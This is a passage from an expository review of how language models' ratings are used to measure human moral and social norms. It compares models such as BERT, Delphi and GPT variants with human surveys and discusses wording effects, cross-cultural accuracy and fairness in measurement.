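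A more basic doubt is whether the direction measures morality at all. A list that runs from "slaughter" to "congratulate" also runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Campbell and Fiske's test would require the scores to agree better with people's moral judgements than with their ratings of how pleasant the same actions sound.

### How the scores compared with people's answers

To get human scores, Schramowski and colleagues put 117 questions to 29 students in Darmstadt and then to 234 people in ten countries, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The questions ranged from bare verbs ("Should I kill?") to verbs with a context ("Should I kill time?"), and participants could answer only yes or no. The human score for each question was 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of participants who said yes, so it ranges from −1 if everyone says no to 1 if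 everyone says yes.

BERT's scores correlated with the students' at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79. This was not a very demanding test of generalisation, since nearly all the questions used verbs from the list that had defined the direction ("acknowledge" is an exception). The individual scores are also less impressive than the correlations:

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
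|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

BERT's score for helping old people is close to neutral and below its score for killing time. Its score for eating meat is almost as low as its score for stealing money. The two human groups also disagreed about eating meat, with about half of the students and about 90% of the online participants saying yes. BERT's score was lower than either group's, though no single score could have matched both.

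The paper prints 26 such examples, and across them BERT's scores correlate with the students' at about 0.90. Among the ten that both groups approved of, the correlation is about −0.15 with the students and −0.02 with the online participants. This suggests that the method separated approved actions from condemned ones but did little to rank the approved ones, though ten rounded scores within a narrow range are weak evidence. Schramowski and colleagues note that scores within the positive and negative groups are hard to predict.

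The human scores also have problems. They measure how many people said yes, not how much the action matters, so the students' higher score for having savings does not mean that they valued savings above helping old people. A score of −0.8 for killing people implies that about 10% of the online participants answered yes to "Should I kill people?", and about 20% answered yes for stealing money. Careless clicking is a more likely explanation than sincere approval, even though the researchers had already removed people who failed control questions.

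A score based on the share of yes answers also can't distinguish an act people disagree about from one they don't care about. The students' 0.0 for eating meat may reflect a real dispute between people with firm views. But if nobody cared whether someone travelled to Finland, and participants pressed a key at random, that question would score zero too. A third answer, "it doesn't matter", would have separated the two cases. BERT's zero is instead the average of 64 verbs, so a model and a group of people could both score an action at zero for unrelated reasons.

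### The same method in five languages

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a multilingual model carries the norms of English speakers into other languages, applying the method to Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese.

Their first attempt mostly failed. They made sentence embeddings by averaging a model's numbers for the pieces of each sentence, and the English-only model's scores correlated with the earlier human answers at −0.13. The scores improved after the models were trained further on pairs of sentences that people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The English correlation rose to 0.86, and those for the other languages were between 0.74 and 0.86. Schramowski and colleagues had also used a version of BERT adapted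 to produce sentence embeddings, so their scores reflect that adaptation as well as the statistics of books and Wikipedia.

High correlations in five languages do not show that the models had learned five sets of norms. The human answers included no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, and the questions were not designed to reveal cultural differences. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore also scored film subtitles in different languages and inspected the pairs of translations whose scores differed most. In the multilingual model, the German for "pure poison" ("Pures Gift") scored 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word. The German for "I'll strangle you!" scored 0.90. "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72 in English, apparently because of the words "like you". These worst cases show that single words could decide a score, but not how common such errors are.

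Hämmerl and colleagues used language models to score statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had to reword some statements because the models handled negation badly. Even then, no model's pattern of scores matched the average answers from any of the countries they compared. The models' scores differed between languages, but not in the same way as people's answers.

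### Training a model on people's judgements

Schramowski and colleagues used human answers only to check their scores. Other researchers trained models directly on human answers, which first required a large collection of them.

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave online workers 104,000 one-sentence situations. Most came from two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they have behaved badly. The rest came from short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb", explaining good behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine a judgement with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". The workers wrote 292,000 rules in total.

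Forbes and colleagues describe social norms as unspoken, but their method collects only what workers can put into words. The method also discourages detail. Workers could write a rule against being selfish, but a rule against refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother counted as too specific.

Workers then rated several attributes of each rule, including how good or bad the action was, from −2 to 2, and how many people would probably agree, from 0 to 4. They also recorded whether the action was legal and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. For the agreement rating, workers were reporting something close to a normative expectation.

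For one graph, Forbes and colleagues multiplied the two ratings. An action rated bad that everyone condemns then scores −1 × 4 = −4, the same as an action rated very bad with middling agreement (−2 × 2). They admit in a footnote that treating ordered categories as numbers this way is improper, and say the graph is only an illustration.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a model trained mainly on these rules to predict people's moral judgements. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements, about 87% of them derived from Social Chemistry, and includes phrases such as "not giving up a bus seat". A revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

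The 1.7 million examples in the Commonsense Norm Bank come from far fewer separate human decisions. Jiang and colleagues turned actions into questions and presented them with and without their background. They also reversed many of the rules automatically, changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelling the new version as one to reject.

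Delphi is built on a version of T5 that others had already trained on common-sense questions. T5 is a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training this version on the Norm Bank took about three days. Delphi answers with a label (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase. The phrase for speaking loudly in a library is "it's rude", but it changes to "it's okay" if the library is on fire.

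The table shows how often Delphi's labels matched the workers' on examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020, received no examples in this test.

| Task | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, discretionary or negative | 80.4% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Negative or not | 93.5% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a stated rule | 98.0% | 68.1% | 50.0% |

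Jiang and colleagues most prominently quote an accuracy of 92.8% for Delphi, against 60.2% for GPT-3, but the two figures seem to measure different things. Human judges found 91.2% of Delphi's phrases plausible in the first kind of task and 94.3% when it had to agree or disagree, which averages to 92.8%. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of 52.3% and 68.1%, which are rates of matching labels. By that method Delphi would score about 95.8%, so the comparison understates its lead.

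For research on norms, the 80.4% is more informative than either headline figure because it comes from a test that separates positive acts, such as offering someone a seat, from discretionary ones, such as choosing a seat for oneself. Jiang and colleagues merged the two labels in their other tests because workers do not distinguish them clearly. Merging them is reasonable for a system meant to detect bad behaviour, but it removes a distinction that matters in describing a norm.

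By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4, which scored 79.5% when given no examples. All these figures measure agreement with the workers whose judgements make up the Norm Bank, who were mainly educated white Americans. Delphi had also been trained on judgements by these workers. It correctly labels a kiss on the cheek a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it also labels eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi describes people's judgements, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a model that issues moral judgements also reinforces norms.

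Delphi's scale comes from the people who designed the labels and the workers who applied them. If the labels are coded as −1, 0 and 1, zero means that the choice is up to the individual, whereas in BERT zero had no clear meaning. But Delphi has no label for a contested act. Jiang and colleagues used the workers' judgements from Social Chemistry as training labels and left out the workers' estimates of how many people would agree. A judgement that a worker expected few people to share could therefore become a training label just like one that nearly everybody shares. Another of their sources avoided this problem by including only cases that were not divisive, so the model learned little from it about where people disagree.

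### Asking a chat model for a number

Schramowski and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They showed GPT-3 example answers to "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?", then asked it their yes-or-no questions. 86.48% of its answers matched the majority answer among people, compared with about 54% expected from random answers. Current chat models can answer without examples. A researcher can describe a bus with no free seats and ask, "On a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate), how appropriate is it to stay seated while an elderly woman stands?"

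A model's moral rating depends on two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A model fresh from pretraining might continue "Staying seated while an elderly woman stands is" with "rude" or with "common on this line". The probability of each continuation depends on what people have written in advice columns, novels, forum arguments and reports of surveys. This text is not a representative sample of opinion, because people who write a lot count for more, and disputed points of etiquette attract more discussion than undisputed rules, such as the one against pushing an old woman out of her seat.

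The developer then trains the model further to make it useful in conversation. This typically involves examples of good replies, comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two replies, and sometimes written principles. This training teaches the model to answer the question instead of continuing the text, and to give a number when asked for one. It can also change the number. People comparing replies choose the one they consider better, and may prefer one that is tactful or says that it depends. They are not reporting what riders on a particular bus think. A developer may also want the model to be cautious on some subjects or to decline to take sides.

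Researchers cannot tell from a final rating of 2 how much each stage of training contributed. If the developer has released versions of the model from before and after the later training, researchers can ask both the same questions. But the earlier version may handle the rating scale badly, so a better score after training could mean that the model has learned to use the scale rather than anything new about buses.

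There is also more than one way to extract the rating. Before a model produces a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose the probabilities are 30% for 1, 45% for 2, 15% for 3 and 10% for 5. A researcher who takes the likeliest answer gets 2 every time, which looks perfectly reliable. A researcher who averages over the probabilities gets

0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 2.15.

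Someone who asks once and samples the answer at random from these probabilities will get a 5 one time in ten. The percentages describe how likely the model is to produce each number next, not how many people would choose it. A model could put 95% on a single number for an act that divides people evenly. Some developers do not disclose the probabilities, and if a model reasons at length before it answers, the reasoning may already have determined the number. In either case, researchers have to ask many times and record how the answers vary.

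The wording of the prompt matters too. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 scored 75.2% when the prompt included three examples and 82.8% when it included thirty. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) cites earlier research in which models' moral answers depended on both the language of the prompt and the mix of languages in the pretraining data.

With a chat model, the researcher chooses the end points of the scale, the number of steps between them and whether there is a neutral one. The developer, and the people whose preferences shaped the later training, have already influenced how the model uses that scale. The researcher can still specify whose norm the question is about. For example, "What share of riders on Route A privately think one ought to stand?" has a correct answer. "How appropriate is it to stay seated?" does not, because it doesn't specify which riders the model should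 describe, or whether it should report what they think or what they expect others to think.

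## How closely do current models' ratings match those of people?

A survey can show whether a model correctly estimates how Americans would rate an action on average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models this way. Its 555 scenarios combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as belching, flirting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. The human ratings came from a January 2023 survey, in which 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

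The researchers prompted the model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places without comment. They also explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding one, not on its surface. They asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

The models' estimates explained between 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91% (GPT-5) of the variance in the average ratings. Strimling and colleagues also compared each model with individual participants, by how far their ratings lay from the group's average:

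| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. GPT-5's estimates correlated best with the averages, but GPT-4.5's were closer to them. Correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high overall or too widely spread, so a model can rank scenarios almost correctly and still get the numbers wrong.

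### Where the models went wrong

Some of the errors were large. These are seven of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 missed by most, with each model's error in points:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
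| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |

The models tended to make the same mistakes. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Sampling error in the survey accounts for a small part of this, because a survey average that is too high by chance makes every model's rating look too low. Correlated errors limit how much averaging several models' answers helps. If four models had equally large and unrelated errors, averaging their answers would halve the typical error, but with the correlations found here, it would cut the error by only about a fifth.

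Strimling and colleagues suggest reasons for some of the models' errors. Most people probably took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while the models' ratings fit someone reading a novel. Mumbling sounds rude, but it is the considerate way to talk during a film. Films and novels may make kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than it is to people sitting nearby. The researchers suspect that some social understanding requires more than patterns in text. But GPT-5 rated reading in church too high, so the other three models' low ratings do not seem to reflect a general limit of learning from text.

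### What it takes to beat a person

The comparison with individuals favors the models, because they predicted the average rating while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who knew exactly what Americans on average think of bringing a dog into a dormitory lounge would still score badly if they disliked dogs.

Suppose people's ratings of a scenario follow a normal distribution around the average, with a standard deviation of σ. The average distance between one person's rating and the group's average is then

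σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

If σ is 2, a typical rater is off by about 1.6 points on average. A predictor that is always wrong by exactly 1 point would therefore beat the typical rater, and probably everyone else too. If each person's 50 deviations were independent, people's average errors would mostly lie within 0.17 points of 1.6, and none of the 555 participants would be likely to have an average error below 1 point.

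A standard deviation of 2 is realistic, because the typical standard error of a scenario's average was 0.32 with about 40 ratings per scenario, and 0.32 × √40 is about 2. Some real participants stay close to the average on everything. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates, which were off by 0.95 points on average, were more accurate than those of 96% of participants.

A more informative measure is the number of people a researcher would need to survey to match the model's accuracy. The average of *n* people's ratings has a typical error of about 1.6/√*n*, so GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is equivalent to surveying between five and six people. That is useful for a tool that produces ratings in seconds, but far too inaccurate to replace a survey of forty people.

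Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mainly report what they perceive the shared norm to be, and only partly their own preference. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people try to work out others' attitudes when they make social judgements. On this view, the participants were estimating the same thing as the models.

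This defence is only partly convincing. Bašić and Verrina found that a person's ratings by their own standard often differ from their ratings by society's, so researchers cannot assume that one stands for the other. Even if every participant was trying to report the shared norm, each gave a single noisy estimate, while averaging the group's ratings cancels most of the noise. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ and suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too. Paying them for accuracy, as economists do, would also make the test fairer.

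The calculation above suggests that the contest between humans and language models favours whoever predicts averages, which the models are well placed to do. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats them as aggregators of human opinion, more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training text. However, in a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström says the contest favours humans, because their typical answers define what is correct.

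Häggström also points out that a model can predict what people consider appropriate without behaving appropriately itself, just as people often break norms they know.

### Averages, spread and individuals

The result for American averages also holds for other scenarios. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 727 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, rated 144 moral scenarios from −4 to 4. The correlations between four models' ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. The lowest was for GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, so a high correlation on a task like this is not new.

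The models differ more clearly in the size of their errors than in their correlations. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its typical error was 1.0 point, compared with 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model. The averages from two random halves of the participants differed by 0.23 points, so repeating the survey would have been considerably more accurate than asking either model.

Half of the scenarios came from earlier studies and may have been in the models' training data. The other half were new versions that changed the meaning, for example by making the victim more vulnerable. The correlations were slightly lower for the new versions (0.89 to 0.95) than for the originals (0.97 to 0.98), but the average size of the errors did not differ significantly. Memorised examples therefore cannot explain most of the agreement.

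An average can hide disagreement, so Dillion and colleagues also tested whether models can estimate how people's ratings are distributed. Asking a model directly what share of people would choose each rating, or what the standard deviation would be, worked better than asking it the same question hundreds of times and treating its answers as if they came from different people. Researchers have often used the second method, but it was among the worst. The best form of the question depended on the model, and GPT-3.5 did badly when asked for shares.

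Models could predict fairly well where people would disagree, but their confidence in a rating was a poor guide to its accuracy. Predicting individuals' answers was harder. When Llama 3.3 answered questions about family values in the role of 16,000 real survey participants, using details such as age, religion and education, its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.28.

### Ninety societies

A model could do well on all these American tests but poorly on norms elsewhere. In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues reported how well four models estimated the average ratings that people in each of 90 societies gave 150 everyday scenarios. They compared the estimates with results from their earlier survey. They first explored GPT-5's answers, then preregistered their two main findings and confirmed them in three newer models.

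| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of measured differences | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Share of people beaten in the average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

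The first column of figures gives the spread of societies' averages in each model's estimates as a share of the spread in the survey. All four models made societies look much too similar. Some of the survey's spread is sampling noise, but removing it raises the models' shares only to between 47% and 54%.

The two columns of correlations show that the models ranked scenarios well within a given society, for instance rating laughing as more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, but ranked societies poorly for a given scenario. A model that ignored the name of the society and always gave the world average would produce much the same pattern, because ratings vary far more between scenarios than between societies. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

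The last column shows that the American result does not hold in every society. GPT-5 beat 99.1% of the American participants, but only 55% of people in the average society and 5% in the society where it did worst, even though it again had the advantage of predicting an average. One reason may be that the models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale that spans five points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest such bias and beat the most people, while GPT-5.4 had the largest and beat the fewest.

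In general, the models were more accurate about behaviour that people would criticise as vulgar, even allowing for how much societies differ over it. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. A travel guide will warn tourists not to kiss in public but is unlikely to mention newspapers. This explanation is tentative, because the survey covered only 15 kinds of behaviour.

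The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between error and the United Nations' development index of −0.52 to −0.77. This seems to be because more developed societies tended to have less unusual norms and to draw sharper contrasts between scenarios, rather than because the models know rich countries better. When Eriksson and colleagues took both properties into account, most or all of the link with development disappeared. The contrasts probably matter because the models exaggerate them. Their ratings of different scenarios were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as people's, which causes less error where people's own ratings are widely spread. Still, societies with sharp contrasts are mostly the developed ones, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

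Asking in English might have caused the poor results. For 16 societies, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios in the language of the local survey. Average errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the models' estimates differed more between societies. These larger differences are an improvement only if they match those in the survey. When the researchers asked about each of four societies in all four of their languages, the extra variation matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two.

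None of the four models could tell Algeria's norms apart from Saudi Arabia's. The two countries are especially suitable for comparison because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model fully captured the differences between them, its estimated differences would rise by one point for each one-point rise in the survey differences. They rose by at most 0.10 points in English and 0.06 in Arabic, and in some cases they fell.

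Most people in the survey were students, but this seems to explain little of the mismatch with GPT-5's ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its correlation with students' averages was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when they asked about people in general.

On the whole, models were no better at judging how norms have changed than someone who guessed that everything had become more permissive. Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate what ratings had been twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with those between two surveys. GPT-5.4 got the direction right for 46% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%. Guessing "more permissive" every time would have been right for 56%.

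When the researchers asked for ratings without naming a society, the models tended to give their own, partly inaccurate, version of American norms. In three of the four models, the ratings were closest to that model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the ratings did not match the actual American survey especially well, since between 3 and 23 other societies were closer.

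Models also misjudge broad moral values. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study in which models underestimated how much people in most countries value equality and purity. The gap was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and asking in local languages did not remove it.

### What happens after someone breaks a rule

Several theories of norms treat people's reactions to violations as important. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can predict these reactions. They took 450 violations from Social Chemistry and asked 871 Americans how the violator and various observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. Six models answered the same questions.

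People expected the reaction to depend on who was watching:

| Expected reaction | Family or close friend | Coworker or acquaintance | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the violator | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

The models expected far more interference than people did. They chose gossip and verbal confrontation too often, although the larger models shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger. Some smaller models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percentage points. People thought observers would gossip but should not. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

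The models were also inaccurate about observers' feelings. People expected the violator's close friends and relatives to feel some shame or guilt themselves. A mother whose son stays seated while an old man stands, for example, may well be embarrassed for him. Shame and guilt together made up about 19% of the emotions people reported for these observers, but between 4% and 11% in the models' answers. For all other observers, the models' figure was close to zero. The observers in the models' answers mostly blamed the violator.

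When Rai and colleagues reduced the answers to whether an observer would impose any sanction, the models did worst for strangers. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of predicted sanctions that were correct with the share of actual sanctions the models predicted, was 0.48. Part of the decline arises because F1 tends to fall as sanctions get rarer. A model that always predicted a sanction would score 0.88 if observers sanctioned 78% of violations, but 0.57 if they sanctioned 40%.

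The human answers are a limited benchmark. Some scenarios had as few as three raters, and raters reported what they expected to happen, not what did happen. Rai and colleagues note that people may overestimate how often others punish. If so, the models' ratings are even further from the truth. In the study of littering, bystanders seldom intervened directly.

The researchers suspect that outrage is over-represented in training text, or that later training rewards clear condemnation, but they could not test either explanation. They also warn that people who ask a model how others will react may come to believe their community is harsher than it is, which would be a new source of pluralistic ignorance.

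### Changing the question

Rai and colleagues expect their results to hold with other wordings of their questions, but they did not test this. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on the kind of question. People's moral judgements also shift with wording and order, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, but the effects in models can be much larger.

The most detailed evidence concerns yes-or-no questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten models, with over 1.35 million trials in all. A consistent model that says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?". Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model favours an action when "yes" means approval, and *p*₂ the probability when "no" does. Then

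stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, and bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

Suppose a model says yes to "approve" 5% of the time and to "oppose" 4% of the time. It favours the action in 5% of its answers to the first question and 96% of its answers to the second. Its stance is 0.01 and its bias is −0.91. Either question alone would suggest that the model had a firm opinion, but the two opinions would be opposite.

Huang found a bias of −0.91 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answered without reasoning first. By printing the answers in both orders, he could attribute −0.70 of the bias to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the usual comparison showed almost no bias (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied everything else, the model still leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether that answer meant approving or opposing.

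This casts some doubt on older results from yes-or-no questions, such as GPT-3's agreement with the majority in the study by Schramowski and colleagues. However, dilemmas are unusually sensitive to wording, because a small change can alter a close decision. Wording would probably matter less for a question about pushing an elderly woman out of her seat.

Ratings on a scale were much steadier. When Huang varied the wording, the scale's length and direction, and whether the question was about the action or its alternative, a model's estimated stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings also agreed well with decisions that models stated in their own words and another model classified (median correlation 0.87). A researcher who wants a model's view of an action should therefore ask for a rating or a free answer rather than a bare yes or no.

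Even on rating scales, the order of the answers can affect the results, at least in small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order shifted the average answers of a model with 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a whole point on the six-point scale of the 90-society survey. But *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found an average change of only 0.03 across models and a correlation of 0.93 between results from the two orders.

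One remedy is to present the scale in both orders and average the scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does this with a moral questionnaire, because it was unclear which order came closer to the model's real profile. The average no longer depends on the order, but it can still be misleading. A model that always answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, whichever end means agreement, scores 5 in one order and 2 in the other. The average of 3.5 looks like a moderate opinion, although the model has not expressed an opinion.

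Eriksson and colleagues also tried asking how appropriate an action was in a society, without mentioning survey participants, and separately tried a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation across societies changed by up to 0.10, but every model still underestimated the differences between societies in every version, so that finding deserves more trust than any single rating.

Rewording a question can also change its meaning, and then the answer should change too. Dillion and colleagues criticise a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues, in which models matched people less well on reworded scenarios. Some of the new versions made little sense, such as one about a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". When a model and a group of people disagree about a sentence like that, it is hard to say which is mistaken.

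Newer models have not consistently done better. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than GPT-5 at ranking societies, though the two ran with different reasoning settings. In Huang's tests, Claude Opus 5 showed little bias when it reasoned at length, but several kinds of bias when it did not reason first. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how biased it was. Eriksson and colleagues' results may not carry over to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which they used to check drafts of their paper.

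## Can a model's rating count as a fair measurement of norms?

A fair measurement of a norm could be one that is accurate, or one that treats the groups whose norms are at stake even-handedly. These aims can conflict even when nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose 90% of a city's bus riders belong to one community and 10% to another, where people think offering a woman a seat implies that she looks frail. On a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate), the larger community rates staying seated 2 on average and the smaller one rates it 5. The average over all riders is 2.3.

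| Model's rating | Error for the city | Error for the larger community | Error for the smaller community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only separate ratings could be accurate for both the city and the smaller community. A single rating of 2.3 matches the city exactly but is far off for the smaller community, and a rating of 3.5 is off by the same amount for both.

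"Even-handed" could mean equal errors for each community, which favours 3.5, or equal weight for each rider, which favours 2.3. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that disputes like this look mathematical but are about values. Their main example is COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. A system like this cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to choose between them.

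A rating can be accurate even if the norm it measures is unjust. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi, their model of people's moral judgements, on statements that each of 213 kinds of people has each of 38 human rights. Its output disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about groups such as the poor and the homeless. They counted every disagreement as bias, which is a reasonable test of how a system treats people but not of how well it measures opinion. If the workers who supplied Delphi's training data were prejudiced against these groups, a disagreement could accurately reflect their opinion.

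### What the number might reflect

A model's rating could reflect a society's norms, patterns in text, the views of the people who labelled its training examples, or its developer's aims. Each possibility suggests a different test:

| Possible source | What one would expect | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A society's norms | Ratings differ between societies, and over time, in the way that surveys and conduct do | Compare ratings with surveys from societies whose norms differ |
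| Patterns in text | Ratings follow how people write about an act, even where that departs from the norm | Retrain a small model without some of the text |
| Labellers' views | Ratings change when different people label the same examples | Train two copies on labels from different groups |
| The developer's aims | Ratings change in later training, mostly on subjects the developer cares about | Compare versions from before and after that training |

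Current models do badly on the test for societies, since they capture only a small part of how norms differ around the world. Some features of their ratings are also unrelated to norms. When Strimling and colleagues asked for estimates to two decimal places, Claude Sonnet 4's answers clustered at a few values, including 1.25, 2.35 and 7.85, though there is no reason to expect Americans' average ratings to cluster that way.

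Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many about gender, race or other identities, and paid workers to correct its answers. A version whose training data included these corrections disagreed with human rights in 0.68% of cases, down from 1.30%. The change came partly from the new labels and partly from the developers' choice of questions, which was meant to reduce bias. Accuracy on the original test barely changed. Two models can therefore match a set of human labels about equally well and still differ on important questions.

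A norm affects what people write, and what they write affects the model's rating. On the causal definition of validity that Borsboom et al. defend, this could be enough to make the rating a valid measurement of the norm, though perhaps a poor one. But this influence stops when training ends. If riders change their minds next year, this year's model will give the same rating as before, unless it can look up newer text.

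Schramowski and colleagues attribute BERT's "moral direction" to an unknown group of people, the writers of its training text, and say that it may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century. Since the human scores also depend on who took part, they claim only that the model's scores and the human scores agree empirically. Their online survey was meant to cover every continent, but only five of its 234 participants were from Africa, four from Nigeria and one from Ethiopia.

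### How much agreement with people proves

The best argument for model ratings is that current models predict average American ratings well, even for newly written scenarios they have not seen. Strimling and colleagues conclude that language contains a wealth of knowledge about norms. If so, a model can extract some of that knowledge without anyone first defining a norm.

A model's success on test cases is more impressive the more those cases differ from its training examples. Delphi's test examples came from the same forums and the same pool of workers as its training examples. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish success on such examples from predictive validity, which requires scores to predict something outside the measure. A rating of staying seated, for example, might be tested against how often other riders glare at people who do it.

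A rating can also be useful before anyone settles what it measures. A researcher with 10,000 scenarios and enough money to survey people about 200 of them could use a model to pick those where people are likely to disagree. If the model is wrong about some of its picks, the survey will reveal it. The risk is greater when nobody checks. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that picked patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. The programmes used cost as a proxy for need, but Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than equally sick white patients. In one system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

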